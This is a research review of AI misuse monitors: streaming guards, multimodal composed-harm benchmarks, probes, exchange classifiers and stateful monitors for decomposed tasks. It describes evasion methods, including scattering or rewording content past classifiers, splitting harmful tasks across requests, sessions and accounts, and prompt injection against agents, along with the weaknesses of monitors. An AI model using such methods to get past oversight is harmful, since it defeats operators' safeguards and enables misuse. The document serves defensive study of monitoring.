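| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

An ordinary classifier does badly on unfinished answers, mainly because it raises too many false alarms. Training on tokens closes almost all of the gap with a classifier that reads the whole answer. The 7-billion-parameter version beats the whole-answer classifier, but that classifier did unexpectedly worse than its smaller versions, so the result is weak evidence about streaming.

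On average, the monitor stopped an answer after reading 18% of it, or very roughly 75 words. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their length and more than 80% within the first 30%. This speed depends heavily on the data. About a third of the words in FineHarm's harmful answers are labelled "harmful", and they are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end, so the monitor soon reaches four of them. In a 3,000-word film review with one spoiler near the end, any monitor would have to read almost the whole text before reaching the spoiler.

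The counting rule suits fragmented harm because the harmful tokens don't have to be next to each other. But the count never goes down, so false alarms become more likely as a text gets longer. If the monitor wrongly marked harmless tokens independently at a rate of one in 1,000, it would reach four marks in 0.2% of harmless 500-token answers and 57% of harmless 4,000-token answers. Li and colleagues don't report how false alarms change with length.

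Accuracy also fell sharply on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the largest version found 43% of the harmful texts, and 46% of its flags were correct.

#### Qwen3Guard-Stream

The Qwen team looked for the token at which each harmful answer becomes unsafe. They cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a larger model judged whether the text so far was unsafe by itself. This second check is necessary because some models continue harmless beginnings in harmful ways. The first token to pass both tests marks the boundary, and every token from there on gets the answer's label.

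The resulting guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, flags an answer when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. On English answers, its average F1 was 79.2, 81.8 and 81.1 for the three model sizes, compared with 82.0, 83.7 and 83.9 for guards of the same sizes that read the finished answer. Streaming therefore lowered F1 by 1.9 to 2.8 points.

To test how early the guard flags unsafe content, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. In almost 86% of them, the guard raised its first flag within that sentence. On 569 examples that also included the model's reasoning before the answer, which tends to be long and unstructured, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. The team had removed examples on which annotators disagreed, so the remaining ones were probably easier than average.

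#### ShieldHead

ShieldHead is a small network that reads the last layer of the chatbot's own model, much like a probe. It adds 0.4 milliseconds to the 48 that the model needs for each token. At the start of training, every token has the label of the whole prompt or answer. Xuan and colleagues then compare each token's activations with a typical "safe" and a typical "unsafe" pattern, and gradually move the token's label towards the closer one. These refined labels raised the average F1 on answers by 1.7 points, whereas unrefined token labels were slightly worse than none.

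ShieldHead is trained to judge a whole answer at its final token, so its average F1 of 84.3 on answers doesn't measure early detection. Xuan and colleagues don't report how much of an answer it needs or how stopping early affects its results. They also tested its token scores on 2,694 tokens from 30 labelled conversations, and its F1 was 84.7. But 65% of those tokens were unsafe, so a monitor that marked every token unsafe would have scored 78.6.

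### Flags that come too early

An ordinary F1 score doesn't measure when a monitor flags an answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, follows the usual practice of counting an answer as unsafe if a streaming monitor flags it at any point. A monitor that reacts to the prompt and flags the first word gets full credit for a harmful answer, even if the answer only becomes harmful much later.

The early version of Lenin and colleagues' guard mostly judged the prompt. On answers that turned harmful partway through, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. In a later version, 37% of the false alarms on the benchmarks still came within the first three tokens.

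They corrected this by training a copy of the guard on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, then averaging the copy's weights with the original's. The final guard's average F1 on six benchmarks was 83.6, level with the best guards that read finished answers. That comparison is somewhat generous, because they chose the thresholds on the same benchmarks and used errors on them to design the new training data. Choosing the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and testing on the other half gave 83.3.

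Averaging the weights also lost some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round of training, the averaged guard had a recall of 47.6% on harm that begins partway through an answer, compared with 72.6% for the corrected copy alone. The averaged guard had the higher benchmark F1, at 81.0 compared with 76.3, so choosing by F1 would have favored the guard that missed more of the late harm.

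## What if the parts are harmless and only their combination is harmful?

Cutting a text into smaller pieces helps a monitor when one piece contains the harm. In composed harm, only the combination is harmful, so the monitor has to judge the parts together. The best evidence on how well monitors do this comes from pictures paired with text, because researchers can change one and leave the other alone.

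### Why separate scores fail

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, use the example of someone showing an AI model a photograph of a dish and asking a question about it. Only one of the four combinations of photograph and question is unsafe.

| | "Describe this dish" | "How should I serve this?" |
|---|---|---|
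| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Safe | Unsafe |

Suppose a monitor scores the photograph and the question separately and takes the higher score. It can flag the unsafe pair only if the photograph of spoiled food or the question about serving scores high. A high score for the photograph would also flag people who only want a description of it, and a high score for the question would flag everyone who asks how to serve fresh food. More accurate scores for each part don't help, because a perfect monitor would rate both parts as harmless. Chunking fails for the same reason when the parts are in different chunks.

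Adding the scores works in this example. If spoiled food and serving each score 1 and everything else scores 0, only the unsafe pair reaches 2. But these scores measure whether a part could contribute to some danger. A long text may contain many such parts that are unrelated to each other, and their scores would soon add up to 2 as well.

For other combinations, even adding the scores of the parts fails. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the caption "look how many people love you", which is cruel over a picture of a tumbleweed and kind over a picture of people. If "love" becomes "hate", the tumbleweed meme is harmless and the one with people becomes cruel. If the tumbleweed and people pictures score *T* and *P*, and the "love" and "hate" captions score *L* and *H*, then the cruel memes score *T* + *L* and *P* + *H*, and the harmless ones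 score *T* + *H* and *P* + *L*. Both pairs add up to *T* + *P* + *L* + *H*, so no threshold can have both cruel memes above it and both harmless ones below it.

A monitor could judge the chunks of a long text in pairs, but a text of 64 chunks has 2,016 pairs. If errors were independent, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless pair in 200,000 to keep the false positive rate for the whole text at 1%. Checking for harm split across three chunks would mean judging 41,664 combinations. Reading the whole text at once avoids this problem, but the harmful content is then diluted again.

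### Memes with harmless counterparts

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a set of 10,000 memes to test whether classifiers can combine a picture with its caption. They discarded memes containing slurs, because a classifier could detect those from the caption alone. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a "benign confounder", a replacement picture or caption that makes the meme harmless with as small a change as possible. A classifier that flags a meme based only on its caption will also flag the harmless meme with the same caption.

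Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier that saw only the picture was right about 53% of the time, and one that saw only the caption was right 62.8% of the time. Averaging the scores of separate picture and caption classifiers gave 63.2%, so adding the picture this way barely helped. The best model that processed both together reached 69.5%, and people reached 84.7%. Some of the human errors were probably disagreements about what counts as hateful, since agreement between annotators was only moderate.

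These models are now very old, but later benchmarks also control what each part reveals. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts test items by whether the picture and the text are each safe alone. Composed harm is the case where both are safe but the combination is not. *CSR-Bench* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks often used items with an obviously unsafe part, which a model could reject without considering the other part.

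### People and newer models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can't See the Forest for the Trees*, created 1,000 pairs of a harmless picture and a harmless sentence that are unsafe together, and 500 pairs in which one part looks unsafe but the combination is harmless. Three annotators judged the picture, the sentence and the pair separately, and the team discarded the 4.7% of pairs that failed these checks.

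People had an average accuracy of 92.9%, while nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 43.5% and 66.7%. Claude 3 scored highest, but it flagged 98.9% of the safe pairs as well as more than 99% of the unsafe ones. A rule that flagged every pair would also have scored 66.7%, because the average covers two groups of unsafe pairs and one group of safe ones. Telling the models to answer safely mostly made them flag more pairs of both kinds. For example, the share of unsafe pairs that Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged rose from 75.0% to 80.9%, but the share of safe pairs it passed fell from 39.3% to 31.2%.

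Newer models did better on a larger benchmark from Apple, though still much worse than people. For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 photographs with accompanying text, and annotators rated the photograph, the text and the combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. At separating unsafe combinations from all others, people had an F1 score of 91.0, while the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both scored 74.6. The human score is slightly inflated, because the team compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own.

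In one comparison, five models were about 90% accurate when the photograph, the text and their combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% accurate when the combination alone was unsafe. The 20% to 55% range is imprecise because it rests on only about 40 items, judging by the annotation counts. More convincingly, in 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had judged both the photograph and the text correctly when it saw them separately, so it failed only at combining them.

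Some of the weaker models did better when asked to assess the photograph, then the text, then both together. GPT-4o's F1 score across the three ratings rose from 45.8 to 54.4, but the stronger Gemini 2.5's score fell slightly, from 65.3 to 64.3.

### When one part gives the answer away

A high score on such a benchmark doesn't always mean that a model combined the parts. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, examined MSSBench, which pairs the same request with a safe and an unsafe scene. In one pair, the user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, and the photographer is either above a rail yard or standing on the track. The unsafe pictures in the benchmark's chat section came from the web and were usually larger than the safe ones, which came from an existing photo collection. A rule that labeled a picture unsafe if either side was longer than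 640 pixels was therefore right 82.3% of the time.

Barrios and Barrios then selected 88 pairs of pictures with matching sizes. The table shows accuracy on the full chat section and on this corrected set.

| Model or rule | Full set | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 71.0% |
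| Picture-size rule | 82.3% | 50.0% |

The models did about as well without the size difference, so they were probably not relying on it. The best of them also did much better than the models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested, although on different benchmarks. But even Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 5.7% of the safe cases in the full set and missed 17.5% of the unsafe ones. At those rates, if one case in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 1.4% of its flags would be correct. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms, since every safe case here uses a request that also appears with a dangerous scene.

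Some of these errors come from a badly placed threshold. In a separate test of 14 small open models, Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88.0% of pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. Random scores would also produce a gap between these two figures. For the two models that ranked scenes best, Barrios and Barrios estimate that a better threshold would close about a third to a half of the gap in excess of what random scores would produce. Most of the rest comes from overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe scenes.

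A good score on the corrected set still doesn't prove that a model uses both parts. Zhang and colleagues found that each picture in MSSBench has the same label for every request, so a model could do well by recognising dangerous scenes and ignoring the request. All five public benchmarks they audited had some shortcut based on the picture. When they paired the same picture with a harmless and a harmful request, the text contained a shortcut instead. A probe given a blank grey image in place of the photograph still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about 96% of the time.

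They therefore built 600 groups of four cases, arranged like the table of fresh and spoiled food. A rule that uses only the picture gives the same score to both cases with the dangerous scene, and a rule that uses only the request gives the same score to both cases with the request to act, so neither can rank the unsafe case first in more than half of the groups. Probes were trained to read the internal activations of two small models after both parts had been processed. They ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2-2.2B.

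When Zhang and colleagues instead processed the picture and the request separately and gave the probe both sets of activations, it still succeeded in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups. This linear probe adds a score for the picture to a score for the request, which is enough for the spoiled food example. So the test shows that the probes need both parts, but it mostly doesn't show that the models combine them in a more complex way. A set built like the four memes about love and hate would be a harder test, because addition can't solve it.

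### Probes that learn the wording

A model's activations can contain the information a monitor needs even if a particular probe hasn't learned to use it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, with accuracy mostly above 95%.

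The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. After GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged at most about 17%. On harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, false positive rates were between 40% and 80%.

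A probe that relies on wording has little evidence of harm when every part of a text is worded harmlessly. These probes were simple, though. They read only the last token of a prompt, and their training data combined one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset written in a different style, so wording was an easy way to tell the two apart. Wording would be less useful if the training examples used the same words in both harmful and harmless combinations, as Hateful Memes does.

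Even with such examples, a probe may not work on unfamiliar data. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, probes trained on one public benchmark and tested on another caught 6% to 14% of unsafe cases at a false positive rate of about 5%. Probes trained on the second benchmark caught 34% to 89%. These probes used only the picture, so the result doesn't show how well a probe trained on both parts would transfer.

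### Judging the answer together with the prompt

In a chatbot, the two parts can be the prompt and the answer. Anthropic's older system had a separate classifier for each. Cunningham and colleagues describe how people testing that system got past it by scattering harmful content or having it reworded, so that the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. An output classifier that isn't given the prompt can't reliably catch this.

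The team replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then rechecks the exchange as the answer grows. It needed no special training, because they gave the existing input classifier the answer as well as the prompt. They expected this to help with scattered content too, since the pieces often come back together in the answer.

Testers found 13 serious failures of the old system in 695,000 queries, and 2 of the exchange classifier in 226,000. As before, a serious failure is an attack that gets detailed answers to most of the eight target questions. The old system's failure rate was therefore 2.1 times as high:

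(13 / 695,000) / (2 / 226,000) ≈ 2.1.

This ratio is very uncertain because it rests on 15 failures. If the old system's true failure rate is θ times the new one's, its expected share of all the failures is

695θ / (695θ + 226).

The observed share is 13 out of 15, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 59.5% to 98.3%. This corresponds to θ between about 0.5 and 19, so the data are compatible with the exchange classifier being anywhere from half as robust as the old system to 19 times as robust. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time.

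Even this interval may be too narrow. It assumes that failures are independent, but a tester who finds one successful attack can often adapt it into another.

Two later systems also judged whole exchanges. One had 5 serious failures in 569,000 queries, and the other had 1 in 198,000. The old system's failure rate is 2.3 times the combined rate of all three exchange-based systems, with an interval of about 0.9 to 6.5. This is somewhat stronger evidence, but the later systems had newer classifiers, and the team had changed the testers' rewards and half of the target questions.

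The original comparison also changed more than whether the classifier had access to the prompt. The old system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The old output classifier was also a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so some of the improvement may come from using a larger model to check the answers. The larger model also explains why the new system uses more compute.

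The logical argument for judging exchanges is thus stronger than the test results. An exchange classifier receives evidence that an output-only classifier lacks, but may not always use it well. Harmless documents in a prompt can also make a guard misjudge the answer, as earlier experiments with Wikipedia articles showed. If someone spreads the parts over separate conversations, a classifier that receives only one exchange has the same problem as one that receives only a chunk containing one part.

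### Does evasion make the answers worse?

Scattering a request and disguising the answer gives the model extra work, which can make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

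Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, where they tested published attacks against several filters that screen prompts and answers. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter, and some of the more advanced attacks that evaded detection were less successful at getting harmful answers. An operator who ran every filter to get this coverage would also have to handle all their false alarms.

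Lower accuracy protects most when a task needs many correct answers. If a task needed ten correct answers, and the model's chance of getting each one right matched its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the model would complete the task about 5% of the time normally and 0.08% of the time under the milder attack. This assumes independent errors and no second attempts, but a user can ask again, compare answers and check them elsewhere. Lower accuracy also protects less when the harmful information is a single fact, since the model may need little reasoning to give it.

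An operator can't rely on the loss staying this large. It differed by almost 17 points between the two attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that preserve more of the model's ability. A more capable model might also answer well despite the extra work. Neither tested attack disguised the answer in a way that depended on the prompt, so the results don't show how much accuracy is lost in the case exchange classifiers are designed for.

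The red-team results account for some loss of quality, because an answer counted only if it was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In all 13 serious failures of the old system, answers to more than five of the eight questions met that standard, even if evasion made them worse.

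## Can a monitor with a memory recognise a task split over many requests?

A monitor that reads a conversation's whole history catches more split tasks than one that judges each message alone, but its first flag often comes before anything harmful has happened. In tests, it also flags far too many harmless conversations for a service where split tasks are rare.

Decomposition is a form of fragmentation in which someone divides a harmful task into several requests that each look acceptable, then combines the answers. It usually involves composed harm. A stateful monitor can respond to decomposition because its record can cover a whole conversation, one account or several accounts, whereas a classifier receives only a single exchange.

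A monitor that judges each request separately detects very little of the harm in a split task. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, split 253 harmful tasks for AI agents into about six sub-tasks each and gave the sub-tasks one at a time to three guardrail models. The models labelled about 97% of the sub-tasks benign. If a model's verdicts on the sub-tasks were independent of each other, it would flag at least one sub-task in only about 17% of the tasks.

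A record of past requests helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose one user in 10,000 is working on a harmful task that takes seven requests, each three times as common among such users as among everyone else. After one request, the probability that the user is working on the task is 0.03%. If each request is independent evidence, all seven multiply the odds by 3⁷, or 2,187, which raises the probability to about 18%. Unrelated requests that are equally common in both groups don't change this probability, so in theory they can't hide the task. In practice, a monitor first has to find the relevant requests in the record, and unrelated ones make that harder.

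### Reading the conversation as it grows

In June 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues published DecomposedHarm, a human-checked dataset of harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests. Its section on AI agents has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task has three to 13 requests, and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. The dataset contains only the user's side of the conversation, so it tests monitors on prompts.

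The monitor proposed with the dataset is a language model that reads all the user's requests so far. After each new request, it estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal and stops the conversation once that probability passes a threshold. According to Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the DecomposedHarm team compared ten models as the monitor. A small model whose instructions included examples or asked it to reason step by step did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost. Mixing random harmless requests into the conversation made the harmful tasks harder to recognise.

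Pramod and colleagues tested the same instructions, along with their own, on newer models and got mixed results. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one. With their own instructions, even a model with 2 billion parameters had an AUC of at least 0.90 when it read the whole history, which supports the claim that cheap monitors can work. But with the original instructions with examples, Gemma 4, an open Google model, gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations. Reasoning step by step made Gemma 4 write 49 to 80 times as much text and raised its AUC by 0.01 to 0.04. It made Qwen3.6 write 38 to 113 times as much and slightly lowered its AUC.

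Reading the history also takes more computation as a conversation grows, just as rereading an unfinished answer does. A monitor that rereads everything after each message reads about 16 times as much text over 30 equally long messages as one that judges each message alone, and about 150 times as much over 300, unless it can reuse its earlier computations.

A long record can also make the monitor less accurate. *Classifier context rot* tested Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as monitors of coding agents. The monitors missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. Repeating the monitor's instructions at intervals through the transcript restored some of the lost accuracy.

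### The harm window

DecomposedHarm counts a flag as correct if it comes at or before the marked request, so a monitor gets full credit for flagging a harmful conversation at its first message. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark that also penalises flags that come too early. It has about 6,200 synthetic traces, records of everything the user, the agent and its tools wrote. For the split tasks, they took the requests from DecomposedHarm and had Gemma 4 write the agent's messages and simulate the results of its actions.

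Each harmful trace has a harm window, which opens at the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the final goal. In one 72-message trace that simulates a theft of company data, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the thief at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag on the draft is too early and a flag at message 71 is too late. The median window in the split tasks is 10 messages long.

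The four monitors in the table all use Gemma 4 and have a false positive rate of about 10%. In the fourth monitor, one call to the model picks out suspicious quotations from the history, and a second call judges only those quotations and the user's first message.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful traces flagged | First flag in the window, best threshold | First flag in the window, threshold set in advance |
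|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | Latest action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Whole history | Overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.5% |
| Whole history | Latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| Quotations from the history | Suspiciousness | 93.2% | 49.5% | 35.9% |

Memory clearly improves recall, but its effect on timing depends on how the operator sets the threshold. A stricter threshold delays the first flag, which can move it from before the window to inside it. For the "best threshold" column, Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that put the most flags inside the window on the test traces. For the last column, they set it on a separate sample of harmless traces, as an operator would have to, and averaged the results over 500 such samples. With thresholds set this second way, the single-message monitor did better than two of the three monitors with a memory. The best monitor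 that used Qwen3.6 instead of Gemma 4 reached 53.8% on the same test traces, but its threshold was also chosen on those traces.

#### Why the flags come early

Nearly all the flags outside the window were early. With thresholds set in advance, at most 3% of harmful traces got their first flag too late.

Part of the problem is a scoring convention. The monitor of overall intent also scores the user's messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. Such a flag would have stopped the harm, but it gets no credit because the window can only open on a message from the agent. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the monitor's result rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

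The team examined 21 of the other early flags, from three monitors, and 18 were on preparatory steps such as drafting a deceptive message or looking up a private person. Two were on steps that were already harmful but were labelled too late, and only one had no harmful content before it. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the score of the best monitor in the table from 49.5% to 63.3%, and opening it 16 messages sooner raised it to 85.7%.

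An early flag can still prevent harm, so the window results understate how useful these monitors are to an operator who wants to stop split tasks. But early intervention is hard to justify, because people also draft messages and look up information in ordinary work, and a reviewer who opens the conversation at that point may find too little to act on.

#### How much the benchmark can show

The benchmark includes a version of each harmful task with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. This lowered every monitor's recall, but only by 1 to 5 percentage points. The dilution was mild, with a 50% chance of one harmless request being added between each pair of consecutive requests. A typical task of seven requests gained three, so 70% of the requests still belonged to the harmful task.

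Gemma 4 was shown the harmful goal when it wrote each trace, so its text might contain clues that a real agent's would not. Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 traces without showing Gemma the goal, and one monitor's AUC fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. The start of each window is less certain, because Claude Opus 5 labelled it and a model from another company chose exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 traces. The timing results exclude 105 of the 1,164 harmful traces because Claude found no action in them that was harmful in itself.

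### Flags on requests the agent refused

Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors respond to what the agent does or to how the conversation sounds. They copied 548 harmful traces up to the first harmful commitment and replaced the next step with a refusal, so the agent never does anything harmful in the copies. At thresholds that flag 10% of ordinary harmless traces, Gemma 4 flagged 28% of the copies when it judged single messages, 47% when it judged the latest action with the whole history, and 95% when it judged overall intent.

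The two monitors that judge actions flagged the preparation before the refusal, but almost never the refusal itself. The monitor of overall intent reacted to both, and on most of the models tested it gave the refusal an average score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. This monitor was asked about intent, and a refusal that mentions fraud appears to confirm that the user's intent was fraudulent.

Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent was about to decline. An operator looking for dangerous users might want them, since the user did ask for help with a harmful task. An operator who only wants to stop harmful output gains nothing from them, and reviewing them takes time away from requests the agent did not refuse. Karne's finding that monitors catch refused requests more often than answered ones raises the same problem.

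The wording of the question matters even more when the harmful instruction doesn't come from the user. The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions meant to take over the agent. When the monitor judged overall intent, its AUC on these traces was 0.52, close to guessing, because the planted instruction is in the text whether or not the agent obeys it. Its AUC rose to 0.985 when it judged the agent's latest action instead.

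### What a 10% false positive rate means

If one conversation in 10,000 contains a split harmful task, a monitor with a 10% false positive rate flags 99,990 harmless conversations in every million.

The monitor that reads the whole history for overall intent also flags about 96 of the 100 harmful conversations, so about one in 1,050 of its flags is correct. The monitor that reads single messages flags about 78, so about one in 1,280 is correct. Memory therefore adds about 17 correct flags to a total of roughly 100,000. For half of the flags to be correct at 95.6% recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, a thousand times lower than it is.

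Raising the threshold can't lower these monitors' false positive rate below a certain point. They give scores from 1 to 10, so if 5% of harmless conversations score 10, any threshold that flags anything also flags that 5%. Pramod and colleagues limited false positives to 10% because most of their monitors had a usable threshold at that rate. At 2%, Gemma 4 had no usable threshold in five of six combinations of monitor and threat.

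A high rate is easier to accept in a first stage that only selects conversations for closer examination, like the probe in Anthropic's combined system. If the first stage had a 10% rate, the second stage would have to dismiss about 999 of every 1,000 false flags while keeping nearly all the correct ones.

### A record across separate sessions

A task can also be split over many conversations, so that no single one contains enough of it to recognise. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to study this. The benchmark includes 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weaker open models can't answer. A language model split these questions, and others that commercial models answer readily, into smaller ones. The monitor had to tell the two groups of smaller questions apart. The detection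 tests use only prompts.

Llama Guard 3, judging each prompt separately, had an AUC of 0.60 (0.5 is guessing) on split tasks. Its AUC was 0.71 on undivided harmful questions disguised in other ways. Training it on a fifth of the data raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. That is a favourable test, because an operator would not normally have examples from the same source as the prompts it has to detect.

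The team then simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. A monitor that read only the latest prompts worked when the user sent many harmful ones, but failed when enough harmless prompts pushed the harmful ones out of its window. In their alternative, the trained Llama Guard scores the user's whole history, and a second model reads the 30 most suspicious prompts together. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.71 for the same model on single prompts. With the trained Llama Guard in both roles, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the second model has to be able to connect the prompts.

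This buffer works like averaging the highest-scoring windows of a long text. It relies on the parts of a harmful task usually looking at least slightly more suspicious than ordinary requests. If they don't, the buffer fills with false alarms and drops those parts.

The buffer's precision at 90% recall was 18.7% when one prompt in 10 was harmful and 17.4% when one in 4,000 was, but this small drop may not show that the buffer resists dilution. If no history had more than 400 prompts, at least 90% of the harmful users in the one-in-4,000 case had no harmful prompt to find. The precision there must then mostly reflect the share of simulated users labelled harmful, and the figure at one in 10 might too. The column headed "FPR" can't be used to check this, because it contains one minus precision instead of a false positive rate.

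#### Combining evidence from several accounts

A record for each account also fails when one person uses several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for related activity across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request together with its conversation. The system then converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and adds it to the group of earlier conversations closest in meaning. When a group contains enough suspicious material from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they belong to one harmful task.

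They tested the system on cybersecurity exercises divided among several agents and hidden in a stream with 100 times as many harmless conversations. It caught 65.8% of the divided tasks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, and the ordinary monitor alone caught 55% at the same false positive rate. In a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, that rate would be about 400 conversations with a mistaken refusal. With only ten times as many harmless conversations, the system caught between 81% and 87% of the divided tasks, at false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the system rarely called the language model that reads several conversations.

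Memory also caused new false alarms. During two months of testing by six people with full access to the system, ambiguous examples stayed in the groups for too long and made later harmless requests look suspicious. In response, the team removed duplicates and showed the language model only the most suspicious examples. Text matching can group the parts of a task only if they resemble each other. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case in which nothing links the requests to one user.

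### Summaries of summaries

Some harm comes from repetition, so no single request contains a meaningful part of it. A user who asks an AI agent to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns, using a method it developed for a version of Claude that can operate a computer.

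A language model first summarises each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt. The model then writes a report on the whole set, which usually comes from one user. The report assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support its conclusion. Human reviewers read the reports that suggest a violation and check the cited interactions, along with a random sample of others.

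At 300 tokens each, 300 summaries total 90,000 tokens. Without them, the monitor would have to read 30 million tokens if the original interactions averaged 100,000 each. The method therefore reduces dilution as well as cost. Because the instructions cover any clearly harmful use, it can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, it flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, which the written description of harms did not specifically mention.

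Anthropic's staff compared a sample of first-level summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues also call the reports on whole patterns highly reliable, but they give no recall or false positive rate for them. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour they found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

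The method suits click farms because a summary of each interaction still includes the click. It is less suited to composed harm because the model writes each summary before it knows what the other interactions contain, so it may omit a detail that matters only in combination. If the film magazine's critic put the two remarks about left-handedness in separate reviews, a short summary of either review would probably leave its remark out. The report would then contain no trace of the spoiler, even though the summaries were accurate.

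### Real cases

Reports from 2025 show that people do split harmful tasks. In November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets. According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, a separate program divided the operation into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues add that Anthropic banned the accounts involved but did not specify in its report how the attackers had distributed the work among them.

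An OpenAI report from February 2025 described people who used the company's models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. Even a full record of one application might look normal, so a monitor would need other evidence, such as one account applying under several names.

In January 2025, a man detonated a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT separate questions about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many people ask about fireworks for harmless reasons, so a monitor would have had to consider the questions together. A threshold low enough to catch three such questions could also flag hunters, novelists and journalists.

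These cases show that records can help investigators, but not how often monitors succeed. Companies can only report the campaigns they find, and investigators working after the fact can take much more time than a monitor that has to act before the next answer.

### The cost in privacy

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of surveillance of users. A monitor that judges each message on its own can discard it after the verdict, whereas a stateful monitor has to keep some information about every user, including those who have done nothing suspicious. If reviewers read every flagged conversation in the earlier calculation, they would go through about 99,990 harmless ones to find 96 harmful ones. The harmless ones would include medical, legal and personal questions, some of which score high because the subject is sensitive.

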